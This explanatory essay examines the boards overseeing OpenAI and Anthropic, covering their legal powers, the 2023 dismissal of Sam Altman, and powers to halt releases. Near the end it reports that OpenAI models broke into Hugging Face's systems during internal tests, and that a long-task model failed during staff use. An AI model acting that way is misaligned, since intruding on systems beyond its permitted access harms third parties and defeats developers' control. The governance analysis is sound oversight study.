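# Small boards that oversee frontier AI developers: their powers, how they fail and what they need

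## Who these boards are and what they can decide

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has given a small group of part-time overseers formal power over its management. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models, and a committee of the foundation's board can stop a model's release. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who own no shares in the company, choose a majority of its directors. A board, board committee or trust with this kind of power is an oversight body. In the best-known use of such power, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned to the job within days.

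### What a board does

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors, the board picks the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everybody else, according to a primer Anthropic published when it introduced its trust in 2023. The board can also dismiss the chief executive, and it votes on matters too large for management to settle alone, such as a merger or an issue of new stock. Directors act by vote, and no single director can give orders. Most directors have other jobs and the board meets only several times a year, so it hands much of the detailed work to committees of a few directors, typically one each for the accounts, executive pay and finding new directors.

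Directors owe the corporation two fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations that come with managing something on another's behalf. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to give the decision the attention a sensible person would. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the corporation's interests ahead of their own and anyone else's. A director who stands to gain from a deal must disclose that and normally doesn't vote on it. Neither duty requires the decision to turn out well, and American courts rarely second-guess directors who had no personal stake, informed themselves and acted in good faith.

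Loyalty to the corporation means different things in different kinds of corporation. In an ordinary company, it means serving the stockholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

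A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things to balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have had to weigh more than the price. PBC directors largely decide for themselves how to strike the balance, and the experts ABC News quoted thought Anthropic had kept wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The few PBCs that already trade on stock exchanges, including the eyewear company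 Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company and offer little guidance.

The PBC form also does not change who can hold directors to account. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for going further than the PBC form. The law let its directors consider the public's interests, but nobody with those interests in mind could replace them if they failed to do so.

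A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organization and its charitable mission. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue directors for neglecting that mission, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. This is why two attorneys general negotiated over OpenAI's structure.

### OpenAI: a nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later moved its model-building into a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, allowed the change in exchange for twenty concessions, which California recorded in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. The most detailed public check on those terms comes from Not For Private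 Gain (2026), a group of legal and policy advocates who regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. As of September 2026 the group rated thirteen of the twenty commitments as met or presumably met, and this finding is more credible because it comes from critics.

The concessions give the Foundation control through a special class of shares, Class N. With them the Foundation alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval before it does any of six things:

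- amend its governance guidelines
- change its mission
- sell or merge material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create another class of stock that votes for directors
- amend its charter to the detriment of the Class N holder

The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a reduction of its own Class N rights.

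Another concession changes the directors' duties. On most business, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC balance profit and purpose, as the directors of any PBC do. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. On these decisions, the for-profit board has something close to a nonprofit's duty. Not For Private Gain points out, however, that OpenAI has never publicly described what it counts as a safety and security matter. A decision to cut the time allowed for testing a model could count as a safety matter or as ordinary scheduling, and the directors' duty depends on which.

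The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. It has a contractual right of approval over the PBC's actions in that field and can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee has used its authority to delay releases. The concessions bar the SSC's chair from a seat on the PBC's board but let the chair observe all of that board's meetings. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the right of approval, so outsiders know little about its terms.

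The nonprofit Foundation's board formally has authority over the PBC's board, but the two have nearly the same members. Bret Taylor chairs both. Until recently, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a voting director of the PBC. If the Foundation's board used its power to remove the PBC's directors, most of those voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

The attorneys general saw the difficulty and required OpenAI to add at least one more director who sits only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. In July OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, with a non-voting observer seat on the PBC's board. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their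 developers intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates frontier models, but will take no part in its OpenAI-related work or any of its model evaluations.

These boards are small. At the end of 2025, eight people sat on the Foundation's board, and four of them made up the SSC. If nobody has left since, the three appointments in 2026 bring the Foundation's board to eleven, the PBC's board to nine voting directors and the SSC to five. Every SSC member except Kolter and Christiano also votes on the PBC's board, where directors may consider profit on every subject except safety and security.

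OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which could disrupt these arrangements. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after the listing.

### Anthropic: a trust that elects the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) oversees the company indirectly. It holds a single share of a special stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain members of the board. The board can halt a release or dismiss the chief executive, but the trust itself cannot. The trust also receives advance notice of some major actions, and its trustees advise the board and management. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust is designed for rare decisions with very high stakes, such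 as whether management evaluates a model for catastrophic risks or hurries to be first to market.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, describes how Anthropic filled them before its stock market listing. Holders of common stock elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four.

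The trust took almost three years to reach that number. Under the 2023 design, its power grew in stages so that it would choose a majority of the board within four years. Its early choices included Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined the board in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed, and Anthropic reported that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

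The trust's majority on the board lasted three months at most. Kreps resigned in May, and by October 7 the trust had not named a successor. Three of the six sitting directors were then the trust's choices, and the certificate in force at the time let the chief executive break ties. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which includes vacant seats. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by appointing someone, so the fault was its failure to use its power rather than the power's design. A deadline for filling the trust's seats would be an easy fix. It would matter most in a dispute, when a tied vote leaves the decision to the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

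Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, compares this with the way a hospital's directors choose their successors. The trustees select new trustees "in consultation with" the company (Anthropic, 2026). Terms last one year. Trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's mid-2026 announcement of the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

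One-year terms have led to high turnover. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Christiano, another of the five, has now sat on oversight bodies at both companies. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined as two founding trustees left. Cuéllar was still a trustee when Bernanke arrived. By late September, *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) was describing him as "Anthropic's global face", which suggests he has moved from the trust to the company it oversees.

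The trust's newest member is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences until a few weeks before he joined. In late October 2026, Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs held four of the trust's five seats and the fifth was empty, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At least early that month, there was also a vacancy among the directors the trust elects.

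### Anthropic's stock market listing

In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the coming share sale to put more pressure on this unusual structure. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on October 26, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. The opening price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

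The trust kept its share, which gives it the right, with no expiry date, to elect a majority of the board. A new single share, Class F, belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else that stockholders decide, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. Buyers of ordinary Class A shares split the remaining 49.9% and, according to the filing, will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses if the number of co-founders in their company stays below three for 90 days.

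This protects the trust from new investors, who might want faster releases and higher profits, because they cannot vote its directors out. But the founders are also the company's senior management, and they now dominate every stockholder vote on matters not reserved to the trust. The 2023 design already included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

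Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from the usual requirement that a majority of directors be independent. This makes the trust's choices matter more, because Nasdaq will not require an independent majority if the trustees do not insist on one.

### Developers with no separate body

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also develop frontier AI, and their boards have the ordinary legal powers, but none of the three has a small body, separate from the owners and managers, that can choose the directors or stop a model on safety grounds. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose directors are also responsible for a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud service. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has been part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026, and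 SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. At Meta and SpaceX, a director who tried to overrule the chief executive on the safety of a model would be defying the person who controls the votes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) gives a rough measure of the difference. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Two of the criteria are whether the board has a risk committee and whether another body outside the board oversees the company.

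| Developer | Risk committee of the board | Oversight body outside the board | Risk governance as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

Stelling and colleagues report that only three of the twelve companies had risk oversight by a board-level committee: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver, and Anthropic. A strict count would be two, because Anthropic has no designated risk committee. Its board approves changes to the company's safety policy and receives reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards, but the lack of a committee kept its score to 25%. Anthropic earned its high mark in the next column for the LTBT. DeepMind's 10% there reflects a mention of "appropriate corporate governance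 bodies", which could be advisers or overseers. The researchers found that at most of the companies, the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether a model goes ahead, without enough challenge from the board.

These scores measure what companies have written down. Alphabet's or Meta's directors may discuss AI risk in a committee that does not appear in their safety frameworks, and a committee that looks strong in a framework may seldom meet. Some of the documents are also out of date. OpenAI's 90% is based on a framework from April 2025, months before the attorneys general secured the SSC's present place in the Foundation and its express power to halt releases. By September 2026, OpenAI had not added either to the framework. The comparison is better evidence of how rare formal oversight bodies are than of how well they work.

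Because so few of these boards exist, each one matters more. At each of the two companies, no more than about a dozen people hold these powers, and most of them have demanding jobs elsewhere. They oversee thousands of employees whose work changes from month to month. What does such a small group need in order to use these powers well?

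## Authority on paper and authority in use

Economists call the legal right to make a decision formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Aghion and Tirole introduced these terms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), observing that people with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers have formal authority by charter and contract. In Aghion and Tirole's account, whether they also have real authority depends mostly on who knows more.

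### How the better-informed side comes to decide

In the model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to decide, and an agent, such as the management, looks for a project to carry out. At the start, the possible projects all look alike to both sides. One is best for the board and one, possibly the same one, is best for the managers. At least one is so bad that a side that knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. Each side can then put time and effort into learning what the projects are worth.

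Let B be what the board gains from the project it would choose if it understood them all. The board learns enough to choose with probability E, and the managers do so with probability e. The last ingredient is α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence: the share of B that the board can expect if the managers get the project they like best. Then

board's expected gain = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the board's cost of learning

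Suppose the directors understand a question one time in five and the managers nine times in ten, and α is 0.7. The directors make their own choice in 20% of cases. In 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), only the managers understand the question, and the directors approve their proposal. In the other 8%, neither group understands it and nothing happens. Before costs, the board expects to gain 0.704B. If it refused every proposal it did not understand, it would gain only 0.2B. So a conscientious board will approve most of what it doesn't understand, and the managers will have real authority over nearly three quarters of the decisions.

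The board could study harder, but it gains less from doing so the more it trusts management. In the model, the gain per unit increase in E is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.37B with the numbers above and falls to 0.145B if α rises to 0.95. Directors who trust capable managers therefore have little reason to look closely. That is sensible if the trust is deserved, but the model assumes α is known, whereas real directors have to estimate it, largely from what the managers tell them.

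Several common conditions on boards lower E further. Overloaded principals learn less about each decision. Principals give urgent decisions only a cursory look, because every day of study delays the project. When several principals share the benefit of supervision, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

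Formal authority can reduce how much managers tell a board. In the model, managers who can be overruled gain from informing the board only if β, the share of their own benefit they keep when the board gets its favorite project, is greater than e, the probability that they understand their options. Managers who understand their options 90% of the time would want a well-informed board only if its choices gave them more than 90% of what they could get by choosing for themselves. Very able managers whose aims differ from the board's have the most to gain from keeping it uninformed.

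A board's power to dismiss its chief executive is closest to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking first, and the principal can take back control later, but doing so causes serious harm. Intervening makes sense only when leaving the agent in charge would do more harm. Even a board with an undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive will therefore tolerate a good deal if dismissal could wreck the company.

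### Does the power to dismiss amount to control?

A common argument holds that a board controls a company if it can dismiss the chief executive. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The board has the legal right to dismiss the chief executive.
2. The directors can tell when they ought to.
3. Once they vote, the dismissal takes effect and lasts.
4. The successor runs the company as the directors want.
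5. The chief executive knows all this and respects the directors' wishes in order to keep the job.

A charter can give a board only the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. Boards seldom use that right, so most of their control has to come from the chief executive's expectation that they might. A chief executive who doubts that a dismissal would last has less reason to fear one. OpenAI's directors put this argument to a severe test in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman.

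### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, who did not work for the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With Altman and Brockman opposed, a majority required all four other members.

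In an October 2025 deposition, excerpts of which are public as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever described how that majority formed. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it was not feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

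Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had "fully believed" Murati and had not checked the stories with the people they concerned. The memo suggested colleagues the board might interview, but he recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to any of them. One episode concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. Sutskever said in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but had since realized that he did not. The directors also had their own grievances. One was that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, as Toner testified, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social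 media, former director testifies*.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports from the trial exhibits that the four directors signed a document on November 16 ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, saying that the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. They praised Murati at length and expected "a seamless transition". Brockman lost the chair but was supposed to stay on as an employee reporting to Murati. He left with Altman instead.

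### The five days that followed

Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a director should have called OpenAI's largest investor first and that he could not get clear answers about the board's reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, according to internal documents shown in court and reported in Luciano-Adams (2026), *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

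The directors were looking for their own way out that weekend. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and thought the other directors were much more supportive, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In a separate meeting, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duties, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings were at stake.

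The board had appointed Murati interim chief executive, but she did not act like its chosen leader. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to stay in the role unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and would not tell the staff how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". On Sunday, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By then, according to the texts Field quotes, Murati had rehired Altman, and D'Angelo knew it.

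More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported on Monday, November 20 that he "deeply regrets" his role and would quit unless the board resigned. The signatories objected to the process and to Murati's replacement. They also had a financial reason to want stability. Employees were expecting to sell some of their shares in a sale led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

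Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire the entire workforce "changed the calculus" for the directors. The offer made the employees' threat to quit far more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement. By November 22, the board had agreed to bring him back as chief executive, though not at first as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Of the original six directors, only D'Angelo stayed, alongside new members whose names Nadella had discussed with Altman.

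OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and they used it. They believed they had grounds, though they had tested their evidence poorly. Altman was back as chief executive within a week, after two successors had briefly held the job, and the episode gave observers no reason to fear the board more.

Aghion and Tirole's model explains only part of this. In it, an informed principal who overrules the agent gets her way, but OpenAI's directors did not get theirs, even though they had, or thought they had, the information they needed. An older definition that Aghion and Tirole quote from the economist Herbert Simon fits better. It says a boss has authority over a worker only while the worker lets the boss's decision determine what the worker does, and the worker will do so only within an "area of acceptance". For nearly all of OpenAI's employees, the dismissal of Altman fell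 outside that area, and no document could oblige them to keep working for the company.

### A law firm's review and a trial

The new board formed a special committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. They attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

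The review supports both sides more than either tends to admit. Its finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is weak support for him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls far short of requiring it. But the directors' own evidence warranted an inquiry before the vote. The members of the committee that commissioned the review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

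More evidence came out in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. After a three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, a nine-person advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw the case out, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict also does not settle whether Altman deserved to be fired. Musk said he would appeal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

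The testimony does correct the early accounts, though. Toner had told the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and WilmerHale's findings agreed. But Murati testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed a safety review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. If a board cannot rely on what it hears about safety reviews, its lack of trust is also a safety problem. Sutskever's public regret is also harder to read as a retraction now, because in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* he still defended the reasons for firing Altman, though he criticized how the board did it. He said he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed".

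These witnesses were describing events from two and a half years earlier, and some had a great deal at stake. Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion, and Microsoft was a defendant. So the texts and signed documents from November 2023 deserve more weight than the witnesses' memories.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

Perhaps the board handled Altman's removal badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were "inexperienced" in board matters, and told the court that they had accepted poor legal advice. They had not interviewed the people named in the memo, told Microsoft, or made sure that their interim chief executive would defend the decision. Nadella called all this "amateur city". If he was right, a competent board with the same legal powers could have removed Altman and kept OpenAI together.

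A more pessimistic view is that preparation would not have saved the directors. A frontier AI developer consists largely of researchers whom competitors are desperate to hire and computing power that somebody else has to pay for, so anyone who can take both elsewhere can undo a board's decision. Nadella testified that he made his offer because he feared the staff would leave in large numbers. That would have been bad for Microsoft whether or not Altman had been candid with the directors, so better evidence of dishonesty might not have changed Nadella's decision.

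Or the board may have been wrong about Altman, in which case the employees helped OpenAI by opposing his removal. They worked with him and may have known him better than the part-time directors did. Sutskever had not verified the stories he passed on, and WilmerHale did not find that Altman's conduct required dismissal. Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" with its members. If this account is right, the episode looks more like a crude appeal process that corrected the board's mistake than a failure of oversight.

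But the letter is poor evidence about Altman's honesty. The signatories had not seen the memo. Murati, who had supplied much of it and stood by her criticisms at trial, signed because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart. An employee could believe that Altman had misled the board and still prefer his return to the company's collapse. Altman also returned more than three months before WilmerHale reported, so even if the dismissal was a mistake, his return was not based on an investigation that found it to be one.

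More evidence would help tell these accounts apart. Time stamps on the signatures would show how many employees signed before they knew of Microsoft's offer, and therefore how much the offer mattered. Microsoft's internal messages from November 17 and 18 might show whether an earlier call and a fuller explanation could have kept Nadella neutral. We can't find out whether the board was wrong about Altman unless someone publishes what the people named in the memo told WilmerHale. A second case would help most, preferably one in which a well-prepared board removed the head of a frontier developer.

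On the present evidence, the outcome was due partly to poor preparation and partly to dependence on staff and capital. The directors acted hastily and stayed silent, so almost no one outside the boardroom had a reason to support them. Microsoft's offer then made their unpopular decision impossible to sustain. Better preparation would have improved their chances, but it may not have been enough.

### Making a removal power usable

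Much of the directors' trouble arose because they could not prepare openly. Sutskever feared that Altman would shut the discussions down if he heard of them. Every additional interview or call to an investor would have raised the risk of a leak. A board can avoid this problem by doing most of the preparation when nobody is considering a dismissal. If it updates its succession plan every year, the plan's existence does not suggest that a dismissal is coming.

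The plan should name someone who has agreed in writing to take over at short notice and to explain the board's decision to the staff. Murati had agreed to the title, but her support ended before the weekend was over. Much of the case against Altman had also come from her, so the directors could have foreseen that she was a poor choice. An experienced outsider or a director with several free months would be safer, even if neither could run the company for long.

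Independent counsel means lawyers whom the oversight body chooses, pays from a budget that management does not control, and retains before there is a dispute. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel. As of September 2026, the group had also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and noted that the Foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive. If that is still the case, the directors would have little staff of their own in any confrontation with the company.

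The oversight body also needs reasons it can publish. Part of the lawyers' job is to turn confidential complaints into findings the body can release without exposing its sources. OpenAI's directors relied on a witness who would not tell her own team what she had told the board, so the directors could say little in public that anyone could check. They might have done better to put Altman on leave for a few weeks while outside lawyers interviewed the people in the memo. Leave is easier to reverse than dismissal, and employees are less likely to resign over an investigation that might clear their boss. But leave would also have given Altman those weeks to organize support.

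Support from funders is harder to arrange. A call to Nadella an hour before the announcement would have been sensible, but a board that needs an investor's permission to dismiss the chief executive has given that investor real authority. Boards would do better to reduce this dependence in advance. A developer's financing contracts could bar a large investor from hiring its staff in large numbers for 60 days after a change of chief executive, if employment and competition law allow it. With such a clause, OpenAI's directors would have had time to explain themselves before Microsoft could hire their employees as a group.

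The stakes have grown since 2023. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in 2026, so a botched dismissal could now destroy much of the money the Foundation plans to give away. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors have more to lose by taking back control, and they should be expected to tolerate more before they do. One risk may have fallen, because OpenAI now has thousands of employees and a competitor would find it harder to offer all of them jobs over a weekend.

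### Anthropic's trust under the same test

The LTBT has less direct control over the chief executive than OpenAI's old board had, because it can act only through the directors it elects. The trustees would first have to learn enough to conclude that something was wrong, then persuade those directors to act, and then hope that the staff accepted the result. The directors learn about the company largely from management, and the trustees learn about it partly from the directors, so the directors can rubber-stamp management's decisions and the trustees can then rubber-stamp the directors' decisions.

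The margin is as narrow as it was at OpenAI. With seven directors in place, the trust's four could outvote the other three only if all four agreed. Unlike Toner and her colleagues, the trustees can replace a director who refuses to act, but that takes time, and they need a replacement who is willing to join the board during a dispute.

Stockholders can also change the trust itself. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected most amendments to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. The "failsafe" provisions let a supermajority of stockholders make changes without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains the right to choose more of the board. Anthropic set a rising threshold because it expected the experimental design to need less correction over time and the stakes to be higher. The 2023 announcement did not include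 the percentages.

There is a fair case for such a clause, because a trust that nobody could amend might fall into the hands of foolish or self-serving trustees, and Anthropic said it did not expect to get the design right on the first try. But on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees could use the clause if they acted together, and they are the people the trust might need to restrain. Executives and employees together defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave, since they had no legal way to outvote it, whereas a similar coalition at Anthropic could prevail by using the clause.

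The formal route may still give the trust some protection. A stockholder vote is slower and more visible than pressure applied by text message over a weekend, and the founders might hesitate to be seen dismantling a safeguard they had advertised for years. Anthropic could strengthen this protection by requiring public notice of, say, 90 days before any amendment made without the trustees' consent takes effect. The trustees would then have time to publish their objections and use their existing powers before losing them.

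The trustees would benefit from such a delay only if they had their own lawyers and a list of people ready to serve as directors. They were slow to replace Kreps, which suggests that they had no such list in 2026.

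## The power to halt a release or a training run

A board will rarely dismiss a chief executive, because doing so can wreck the company. Holding back one model for a few weeks does far less damage, and overseers can do it repeatedly without putting anyone's job at stake. How much control this gives them depends on whether the developer can proceed if they do nothing, and on whether their power covers training and internal use as well as release.

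### Four powers and what silence does to each

People use words like "approval", "veto" and "oversight" loosely for four different powers.

| Power | How it works | If the overseers stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval in advance | Management may not act until the overseers agree | Nothing happens |
| Veto within a time limit | Management gives notice and waits, say, ten days | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
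| Order to delay or halt | Management may act until the overseers tell it to stop | The action goes ahead |
| Advice | The overseers give an opinion and management decides | The action goes ahead, as it may even if they object |

Part-time overseers can stay silent because they are traveling, can't assemble a quorum, haven't finished reading, or were never told there was anything to decide. If management needs their approval in advance, the release waits until they respond, so executives have a reason to answer their questions quickly. If the overseers can only order a halt, the release goes ahead unless they act, and they have to discover the problem themselves. A veto with a time limit delays the release only until the deadline, so executives who want to avoid a discussion can send 400 pages on a Friday and wait for the time to run out.

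Approval in advance is still a poor choice for all but a short list of decisions. Directors who must approve dozens of things a month will understand few of them and, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, will approve most of what management proposes. The OpenAI Foundation has the power of advance approval over six kinds of corporate change, such as a new mission for the PBC. Anthropic's trustees have no such power over models, so any halt would have to come from the directors they elect.

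### Release, internal use and training

Most public debate is about release, when customers get the model. By then the company has trained it, and its own staff may have been using it for weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of its safeguards, therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages.

The power to halt a release does not prevent harm from a model that has not been released. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal tests, and nobody had proposed to release the model mainly responsible. Internal use has also caused problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, then paused their access because the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment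 had not caught.

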